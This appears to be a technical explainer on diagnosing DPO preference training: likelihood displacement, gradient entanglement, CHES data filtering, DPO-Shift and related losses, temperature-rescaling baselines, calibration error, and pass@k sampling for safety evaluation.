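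Both approaches beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports win rates, even though they set the margin in opposite ways. These gains don't establish that either method works by correcting rankings. Filling in the four cells for each method on the same held-out pairs would test that directly.

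## Reading chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately

Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities of a pair leaves its margin unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −105, and training at $\beta=0.1$ lowers them to −110 and −130. The implicit rewards are −1.0 and −2.5, the margin is +1.5, and the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.201. Reward accuracy counts the pair as correct, and the model ranks it correctly before and after training, even though the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

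Very different outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −105 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 | +1.5 | 0.201 |
| Both fall | −110 | −130 | +1.5 | 0.201 |
| Both rise | −75 | −95 | +1.5 | 0.201 |

The average rewards in TRL's log are enough to tell these cases apart. At $\beta=0.1$, an average chosen reward of −1.0 means the log-probability of the chosen responses has fallen by 10 nats on average.

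Training can lower the preference loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

### Why the two log-probabilities move together

The same weights produce both responses, so an update aimed at one also moves the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in weight space in which each rises fastest. One small DPO step then changes them by

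$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

$C$ is a positive number, and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The change in the chosen log-probability minus the change in the rejected one is $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never shrinks the margin. Whether each log-probability rises or falls depends on the inner product. Suppose the chosen gradient has squared length 4 and the rejected one 9. With an inner product of 2, the chosen log-probability rises by $2C$ and the rejected one falls by $7C$. With an inner product of 5, both fall, by $C$ and $4C$. If the two lengths are swapped, an inner product of 5 makes both rise.

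The inner product between the chosen and rejected gradients grows as the two responses share more tokens, and answers to the same prompt often share many. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also found that the rejected gradient often has the larger norm, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall. They don't always fall, though. On TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts, both fell for Llama 3 8B and rose for Mistral 7B.

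### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it. Which ones gain depends partly on the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes one token down lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. One large step gives about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The top token gains about ten percentage points, of which less than one comes from the token pushed down and the rest from the other two.

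This is the *squeezing effect*. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels the effect as long as both responses share the same preceding text, which they no longer do after the first differing token. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the resulting changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The chosen responses lost 11.90 log units and the rejected ones 26.35, much as in the pair above. Unrelated responses lost 27.55, while the model's own most probable tokens gained 5.85. The effect varies a great deal between models. On the same dataset, the chosen responses lost 6.24 units under Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 under LLaMA-7B.

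Squeezing can't fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues found displacement where squeezing should cancel out. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

Their explanation is geometric. The model summarizes the prompt in a hidden vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", and the subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including the negation. In an invented example with two-number vectors, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between the first two is (−1, 1), and a step of that size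 changes the scores by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5% before, they are now about 24%, 0.4% and 76%. "No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", as the loss demands, and the model now says "Yes". (The example holds the token vectors fixed, while real training moves them too.)

### Training toward refusals that made models refuse less

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen and the rejected response. The *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

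$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This score reverses the sign of the gradient formula for the chosen response and uses hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen response's log-probability will fall. Scoring a dataset takes one pass with the model and no training.

To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES range. The chosen log-probabilities fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, a count of textual differences that earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not predict the falls. Hidden vectors nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response raises the raw CHES score. The researchers used a length-normalized version to filter data.

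They then tried to make two moderately safe chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, safer. Each model wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. If only one response was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another.

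The DPO loss fell, and so did the refusal rate. On the training prompts, refusals dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Many decisions changed in the opposite direction to the labels, so this was a real loss of safety rather than confidence inflation.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering worked only when the researchers kept 15% of the pairs or fewer, so it discards most of the data. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest scores, as the theory predicts, and training on either kind alone also lowered refusal rates. Counting the pairs in which both responses refuse or neither does is therefore a simple precaution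 before any safety training run.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

Later methods change the loss so that lowering both log-probabilities pays less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$, usually a little below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-f\,\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

With $f=0.5$, the three outcomes in the opening table no longer have the same loss. The loss is 0.252 when the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, 0.576 when both become less likely, and 0.127 when both become more likely. The change discourages lowering both probabilities, but it favors raising both over the intended outcome, which is undesirable if the rejected responses are harmful.

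Lowering $f$ in DPO-Shift usually raises the chosen log-probability relative to DPO, but it also reduces the margin between chosen and rejected responses. The paper proves that one DPO-Shift step, compared with one DPO step, changes the chosen log-probability by $1-f$ times a weighted average of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, and changes a smoothed version of reward accuracy by $1-f$ times a weighted average of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$. On UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3 8B, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$ was negative for 81.7%.

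Too much of this trade lowers scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of ten. Every fixed $f$ of 0.75 or below scored worse than plain DPO for both models tested. Llama 3 8B scored 6.12 at $f=0.5$, 6.74 at 0.9, 6.44 at 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, so the gains near 1 are small and uneven. The paper also reports a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen responses, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is computed from the chosen log-probability per token, so this confirms the shift but adds no evidence about generated answers.

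Using a single factor for all pairs doesn't always prevent displacement either. In the Pythia-410M runs of *Gradient-Gated DPO*, chosen responses still lost 10.60 log units under DPO-Shift. The paper's own method weakens the push against a rejected response only as that response becomes very improbable. With this method, chosen responses gained 1.2 to 1.3 log units, and the log-ratio grew by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45. The smaller margin here came with less displacement. Judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts.

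In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) examine the KL penalty as a possible cause of falling probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective that penalizes drift only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimum of that version gives each dataset response at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. This shows that the loss permits such solutions, but not that training finds them. Their alternative, SquaredPO, raises the limit to 100%, so the probabilities no longer have to fall, though they aren't guaranteed to rise.

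The most direct remedy is to reward the probability of the chosen response. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds an SFT term for the chosen response and a penalty for rejected tokens that become too improbable. Gemma 3 4B scored 6.15 on MT-Bench with the full method, 5.21 without the SFT term, and 5.15 with DPO, so most of the advantage over DPO depended on the SFT term.

### When a fall is harmless

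A drop in the chosen response's probability is harmless if that probability moves to responses that are equally good or better. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and one of their single-token runs is a clear example. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while the tokens whose probability rose notably were the same word in lower case or with a leading space. They also point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement in that setting is frequently benign.

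In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) question whether a high chosen probability is a sensible goal. They trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with three preference losses and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other models. The best results often came at middling chosen log-probabilities. Models with higher chosen log-probabilities recalled facts better, while those with lower values gave more varied answers and, up to a point, did better on unseen prompts.

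The sign of that point was either a fall in the entropy (spread) of the ten most probable next tokens, after an initial rise, or a drop in those tokens' total probability. With DPO and IPO, the turn in entropy often coincided with the turn in answer quality.

Because the probability has moved to texts outside the fixed pairs, finding out whether the displacement was benign requires sampling from the models. For the prompts whose chosen responses lost the most probability, an evaluator can draw perhaps 20 answers per prompt from both models at the deployment temperature, and have someone label them without knowing which model wrote which. If the tuned model makes the intended decision at least as often and its answers are no worse, the displacement was benign on those prompts. If the tuned model now complies where the original refused, the displacement was not benign, even if the margin looks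 good.

### What the curves suggest and what to check next

The curves to plot are the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training, on held-out pairs.

| Curves | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | The intended movement, though other answers may be gaining too | Whether the reference model's most common wrong answer has become more frequent in samples |
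| Both fall | Displacement, benign or harmful | Samples on the prompts with the largest chosen falls; pairs with high CHES or the same decision on both sides |
| Both rise | The model is learning what the two responses share, such as format or topic | Whether the rejected behavior has become more frequent, above all with safety data |
| Only rejected falls | The freed probability went to neither response | What has replaced the rejected behavior in samples |
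| Only chosen rises | Much the same effect as SFT on the chosen responses | Whether the rejected behavior persists, and whether any rankings flipped |

Even when chosen log-probabilities rise and rejected ones fall, an answer outside the training pairs can also gain probability. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the answer the model had originally favored, which was not in the training pairs, also gained. In another of their runs, the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell, so a pattern seen early in training may not last.

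The average log-probability of chosen responses may stay flat even when some pairs gain 10 log units and others lose 10. It therefore helps to record the share of pairs whose chosen response became less likely, and to sample responses to those prompts first.

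## Testing how much of the gain a change of confidence alone would produce

A fine-tuned model can score better than its reference model simply because all its probabilities have become more extreme, or less extreme, by about the same factor. Evaluators can measure how much of a gain this explains by rescaling the reference model and recomputing the metric.

A single number, the temperature $T$, controls the scale. Dividing a model's log-probabilities by $T$ and renormalizing turns the probability $p_i$ of option $i$ into

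$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at temperature $T=0.5$, and 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at $T=2$. The order of the options stays the same at every temperature. The *scale-only baseline* is the reference model at its best single temperature. Any part of a gain that this baseline reproduces can be explained without a change in the model's decisions.

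### Fitting the temperature

The method is easiest to apply when the model chooses from a list, such as the answers to a multiple-choice question, or between refusing and complying.

1. Collect both models' probabilities for every option on items held out from training, and split the items into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the temperature at which the reference model does best on the metric in question.
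3. On the second half, compute the metric for the reference model, the rescaled reference model and the tuned model.
4. Fit a separate temperature to the tuned model on the first half, and add its rescaled score to the comparison.

The share of the gain that rescaling explains is then

$$\frac{M_{\text{ref}}-M_{\text{ref, rescaled}}}{M_{\text{ref}}-M_{\text{tuned}}},$$

where $M$ is the metric. The temperature should come from the same metric as the final comparison, because the baseline has to show the most that rescaling can achieve. Accuracy needs no baseline, since it depends only on the top option and no temperature changes that.

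Step 4 matters because training can improve a model's answers and make it overconfident at the same time. Here is an invented example with two-option questions, in which each model has the same confidence on every question:

| Model | Right answers | Confidence | Loss | Loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 60% | 0.632 | 0.611 |
| Tuned model A | 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
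| Tuned model B | 80% | 98% | 0.799 | 0.500 |

The raw loss is better for A and worse for B than for the reference model. Rescaling the reference model's confidence reproduces all of A's gain. B answers ten more questions in a hundred correctly than the reference model, but its overconfidence on the twenty it gets wrong raises its loss. B's improvement shows up in the loss only after rescaling B with its own temperature, about 2.8.

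### A gain that one temperature half explains

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to match the share of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. The data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. The metric was the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares, which is the amount of probability that has to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale.

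One of the questions asks what priority increased education spending should have. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". If a model gives these options probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, its distance from the human answers is 0.50, counting each step along the scale as 1. At temperature $T=2$, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.05, and the distance falls to 0.15. If the model instead swaps the first two probabilities, its distance starts at 0.60, and even the best temperature only lowers it to about 0.35, because changing the temperature can't reorder the options.

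In Jo's experiment, the mean distance was 0.22 for the original model, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions, and 0.13 for the fine-tuned model on test questions. Rescaling therefore explains

$$\frac{0.22-0.17}{0.22-0.13}=\frac{0.05}{0.09}\approx 56\%$$

of the gain. This is a rough figure. Rounding in the published means allows anything from 44% to 67%, and the first two means cover the whole dataset, while the third covers only the test questions. Jo also didn't fit a temperature to the tuned model, though it probably needed little correction, since its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the human shares.

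The other 44% need not come from changed decisions. Jo also chose a separate temperature for each question using the human answers, which lowered the mean distance to 0.11. This is lower than the fine-tuned model's distance, and it was achieved without changing the order of the options on any question. A model could therefore achieve the whole gain by learning which questions divide people. A single temperature for all questions measures only uniform rescaling, so the remainder can come from flips, sub-threshold shifts or changes in confidence that vary by question. Counting how often the top option changed would separate the flips from the rest.

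### A gain that no temperature explains

Rescaling did much worse in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, where Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers. A typical prompt asks for one number from a named distribution with given parameters. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per prompt and measured their Wasserstein distance from the true distribution. They tested fine-tuning on exact next-token probabilities and, separately, on sampled numbers. For distributions absent from training, both methods reduced the distance for nearly every model, typically by a factor of two to four.

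They then ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For Qwen3 14B, the distance was 0.246 at the normal temperature of 1 and 0.229 at $T=2$, compared with 0.097 and 0.116 for the two fine-tuned versions. Raising the temperature to 2 thus accounts for about 11% of the larger of the two gains from fine-tuning. At $T=3$ the distance fell to 0.209, but no model produced a valid number more than 30% of the time, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including those needed to form a number.

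For 10 of the 12 models, the original version did worse than both fine-tuned versions, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight and ignored invalid outputs. The original beat both only for Qwen3 0.6B, where at most 9.5% of its outputs were valid at any temperature. Fine-tuning had moved probability to numbers that the original models ranked low, which changing the temperature can't do.

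Baldelli and colleagues also argue against mere flattening on the grounds that the models' perplexity on ordinary text mostly stayed the same or improved. This is weaker evidence, because if a model is overconfident on ordinary text, flattening its probabilities by the right amount also lowers its perplexity. Gemma 3 12B, whose perplexity fell from 56.6 to 36.3, may be such a case. Fitting a temperature to the original model on the same text would show whether it is.

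### The scale-only baseline for DPO

For preference pairs, the baseline follows from a short derivation. Raise the reference model's probability for every whole response to a power $k$ and renormalize:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^k}{Z_k(x)}.$$

The distribution sharpens when $k$ is above 1 and flattens when $k$ is below 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects these power distributions with training that uses the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. Putting $r=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the reference model raised to the power $1+1/\beta$, so a model that learned only to favor its own likely outputs would have this form.

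The implicit reward of a response under $\pi_k$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta(k-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log Z_k(x).$$

The last term cancels in the margin, as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO, which leaves

$$m_k=\beta(k-1)\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $k=1.2$, a pair that starts with a log-ratio of +10 gets a margin of +0.2, and one that starts at −30 gets −0.6. Under pure sharpening, the margin is positive exactly when the reference model ranked the pair correctly, so *reward accuracy should equal the reference model's ranking accuracy*. If reward accuracy is higher, some pairs that the reference model misranked moved toward the chosen response, and each of these is either a sub-threshold shift or a flip.

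Flattening reverses the sign of every margin, so it predicts a reward accuracy of 100% minus the reference model's ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracies are often below 50%, in which case flattening alone would give a reward accuracy above 50%. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr ranked 41.5% of Alpaca Farm pairs correctly before DPO. Flattening that model would give a reward accuracy of 58.5%, which looks like modest learning. Every misranked pair would have moved toward its label, but none would have flipped, because multiplying a log-ratio by a positive $k$ can't change its sign. Reward accuracy should therefore exceed both predictions to count as evidence that the model learned the labels.

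The invented run of 1,000 pairs from the section on falling DPO losses passes this test. Its reference model ranked 46.0% of pairs correctly, so sharpening alone would give a reward accuracy of 46.0% and flattening alone 54.0%, but the actual figure was 71.5%. Sharpening predicts the sign of the margin correctly for 495 pairs and flattening for 505, which is no better than chance. The model had therefore learned something about the labels, even though only 65 rankings changed.

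A baseline for the loss requires fitting one number, $a=\beta(k-1)$, to minimize the average of $\log(1+e^{-a\Delta_{\text{ref}}})$ over held-out pairs. This is a logistic regression with a single predictor and no intercept. Sharpening can lower the loss only if the average $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is positive, and flattening only if it is negative. As long as the margins stay small, the largest drop that rescaling can produce is about

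$$\frac{(\text{mean of }\Delta_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\times\text{mean of }\Delta_{\text{ref}}^2}.$$

If the log-ratios in the invented run follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 30, which fits the ranking accuracy of 46%, this comes to 0.005. The loss fell by 0.107, so uniform rescaling explains less than 5% of the drop. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 93% of the drop came from pairs whose ranking didn't change, because most of those pairs moved toward their labels from both sides of the threshold, which no single $k$ can do.

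### Why token temperature gives a different answer

The identity $m_k=\beta(k-1)\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ holds for powers of whole-response probabilities. Ordinary sampling software applies temperature one token at a time, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proved is not equivalent for responses of more than one token. The two differ because token temperature renormalizes at every token, while the power distribution renormalizes once, over complete responses (*Power-SMC*, 2026).

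*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference between sharpening whole answers and sharpening each token with two-token answers made of the letters a and b. The first letter is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the next letter is a with probability 0.9, and after a b, both letters are equally likely. Answers that start with b have a total probability of 0.4. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities and renormalizing, which gives the power distribution, reduces this to 0.213, while halving the temperature at each token reduces it only to 0.308. The power distribution lowers the probability of a first b more because neither continuation of it is very likely.

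Token temperature can even reverse the ranking of two complete responses. With different numbers, suppose the first letter is "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" otherwise, and the second letter is "a" with probability 0.95 after "a" and 0.6 after "b". Then "aa" has a probability of 0.38 and "ba" 0.36. Halving the token temperature changes these to 0.31 and 0.48. The most likely letter at each position stays the same, but the reversal would appear as a flip in a table of ranking changes.

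Flips in long responses can therefore come from a change of confidence at the token level. To count them, an evaluator can divide the reference model's token scores by a fitted temperature, recompute the total log-probability of both responses, and fill in the ranking table using this rescaled model instead of the tuned one. Single-token answers avoid the problem because the two kinds of rescaling are identical for them.

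### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far it falls short of this. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

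where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% and are right 75% of the time, and that the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$.

Papers define ECE differently. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) squares the gaps, which would turn the 0.11 into 0.0145. Other papers count the confidence in every option, not only the chosen one. ECE values are therefore comparable within a paper but often not between papers.

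ECE is a poor measure of decision quality. A model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) came very close to this result when they trained a model on a calibration term alone. Its ECE fell almost to zero, and its accuracy fell to 25%.

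### How post-training changes calibration

*The Alignment Paradox* compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It defines confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% rose from between 38 and 104 per base model to between 560 and 2,061 per tuned model. Correct answers with that much confidence also became more common, so the error rate among confident answers is more informative:

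| Model | Confident answers, base → tuned | Share of them wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 → 5,499 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 → 6,908 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 → 5,592 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 → 5,326 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 → 8,788 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

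This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers a person should check. But we can't tell how much of the rise came from confidence alone, because the answers changed too. The paper's figures conflict on whether accuracy fell or rose. Its main results show a drop of 8 to 11 percentage points after tuning, but its breakdown by dataset shows a rise of 9 to 15 points. Either way, many answers changed, and a change of scale alone would have left the most likely token at every position unchanged.

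The paper also follows one model, Tülu 3 8B, through its training stages. It made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training therefore added to a rise that had begun with SFT. In a separate test, Mistral 7B went through ten epochs of DPO. Its ECE rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the tenth, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Since the models always emitted their most likely token, the drop in accuracy means that at least about 1,000 answers turned from right to wrong, so the damage went beyond overconfidence.

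The prompt format accounts for some of the difference between base and tuned models. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the confident errors to the changed weights, but in its test, removing the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's) eliminated 49% of the additional errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that the template had a much smaller effect. In six model pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instruction tuning without the template raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The two papers define confidence differently and use different tasks, so the split between the effects of the weights and the template probably depends on both.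 A model and its reference should get the same prompt in any comparison.

Accuracy in those six pairs rose by an average of 3.7 points before the template was added, so both decisions and calibration changed, though the balance between them varied. For example, Qwen3 30B gained only 0.7 points in accuracy while its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.113.

### How much of the overconfidence one temperature removes

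Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the calibration of four chat models after DPO or RLHF. They compared a single fitted temperature with a short round of fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. This allows the same calculation as for Jo's survey data, with ECE as the metric:

| Model | ECE before | With one temperature | After fine-tuning | Share that temperature explains | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning |
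|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 48% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 79% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 88% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 89% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

For three of the four models, adjusting a single number, the temperature, reproduced most of the calibration improvement from fine-tuning. It doesn't change any answers, so it can't reproduce the accuracy gains. The share of the calibration improvement it reproduces depends heavily on the data. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that neither method used for fitting, temperature reproduced 15% of the improvement for Olmo 2 and improved calibration more than fine-tuning did for Vicuna.

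A second version of the fine-tuning also trained on the question text. It raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the original datasets from 62.3% to 83.4%, but left its ECE at 0.090, well above the first version's 0.024. The second version therefore did worse on ECE, although it changed far more decisions. Much of the accuracy gain was specific to the training datasets, since accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only 1.8 points.

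### Following confidence on individual answers

An average such as ECE can stay constant while confidence rises on some answers and falls on others. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) therefore tracks individual test items while six models undergo SFT on translation, question answering or math. It sorts the items into four groups by whether answer quality and model confidence rose or fell between the first epoch and the end of training. Measured by average token log-probability, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose while its answer got worse on 51% of items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On 12%, its confidence fell while its answer improved, and on the remaining 37% both moved in the same direction.

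Other models behaved differently. Flan-T5, a small model, became less confident in better answers on 80% of translation items. The definitions don't cover answers whose quality stayed the same, yet the published shares add up to 100%, so the tables must count these ties in one of the categories. This makes the shares hard to interpret for math, where an answer is either right or wrong and most scores don't change.

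In two small models, most increases in confidence from one epoch to the next came without a better answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose in 53% of cases, but quality improved in only 8%. For BART on math problems, confidence rose in 63% of cases and quality improved in under 2%.

To measure calibration as a whole, the paper uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence sorts good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The ratio got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and better in the other 104. Multiplying all confidence scores by the same positive number would not change their order, so it would not change the ratio. The shifts must come from scores that moved by different amounts on different items, from changed answers, or from both.

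An evaluator can adapt the quadrants by recording whether each decision flipped instead of whether its quality rose. If confidence rose on an item but the decision stayed the same, that item is a direct case of confidence inflation. This method also catches cases that a single temperature would miss because confidence grew on some items and shrank on others.

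## Using repeated samples to tell sharpening from new behavior

Higher confidence in an unchanged choice is itself a change in behavior when a model samples its answers. If training raises the probability of a safe action from 0.6 to 0.9, such a model errs one time in ten instead of four. How much that helps depends on the use:

| Use | What counts | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Most probable action | Safe | Safe |
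| One sampled answer | Share of safe answers | 60% | 90% |
| Ten samples, from which a checker picks a safe one | At least one of ten is safe | 99.99% | 100% |
| Ten samples, all of which take effect | All ten are safe | 0.6% | 35% |

The last row applies to an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly, and to a user who resends a harmful request until the model complies. The improvement in that row is large but still insufficient. The model has to choose the safe action 99.9% of the time to keep the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten tries below 1%.

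### Success rates for each prompt

With long answers, nobody can read these probabilities off the model, because countless different texts may count as safe or correct. Evaluators instead draw $n$ answers per prompt from each model, using the same prompt and the deployment temperature, and mark each answer as a success or a failure. If $c$ of the $n$ answers succeed, the unbiased estimates for that prompt are

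$$\text{pass@}1=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

*Pass@1* is the success rate of a single attempt. *Pass@k*, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, or consistency, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If three of ten attempts succeed, pass@1 is 0.30, pass@2 is 0.53 and pass^2 is 0.07.

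Two models with the same average success rate can behave very differently on individual prompts. Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every prompt, while model B always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@8 is 99.6% for A and 50% for B, and pass^8 is 0.4% for A and 50% for B. It is therefore worth plotting each model's success rates on individual prompts before averaging them.

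### How many answers to draw

One answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, and adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding answers per prompt. Comparing two models on a single prompt requires many more answers to that prompt. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 requires about 30 answers per model, and a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 requires about 280.

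The rarer a failure is, the more answers an evaluator needs to detect it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs about three divided by its rate, or 300 answers for a failure rate of 1%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that tests with three or fewer answers per prompt underestimate the risk in operation. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from Llama 3.1 8B led to the same verdict as five answers for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. Five answers can also miss failures, since a prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in ten has a 59% chance of drawing none in five.

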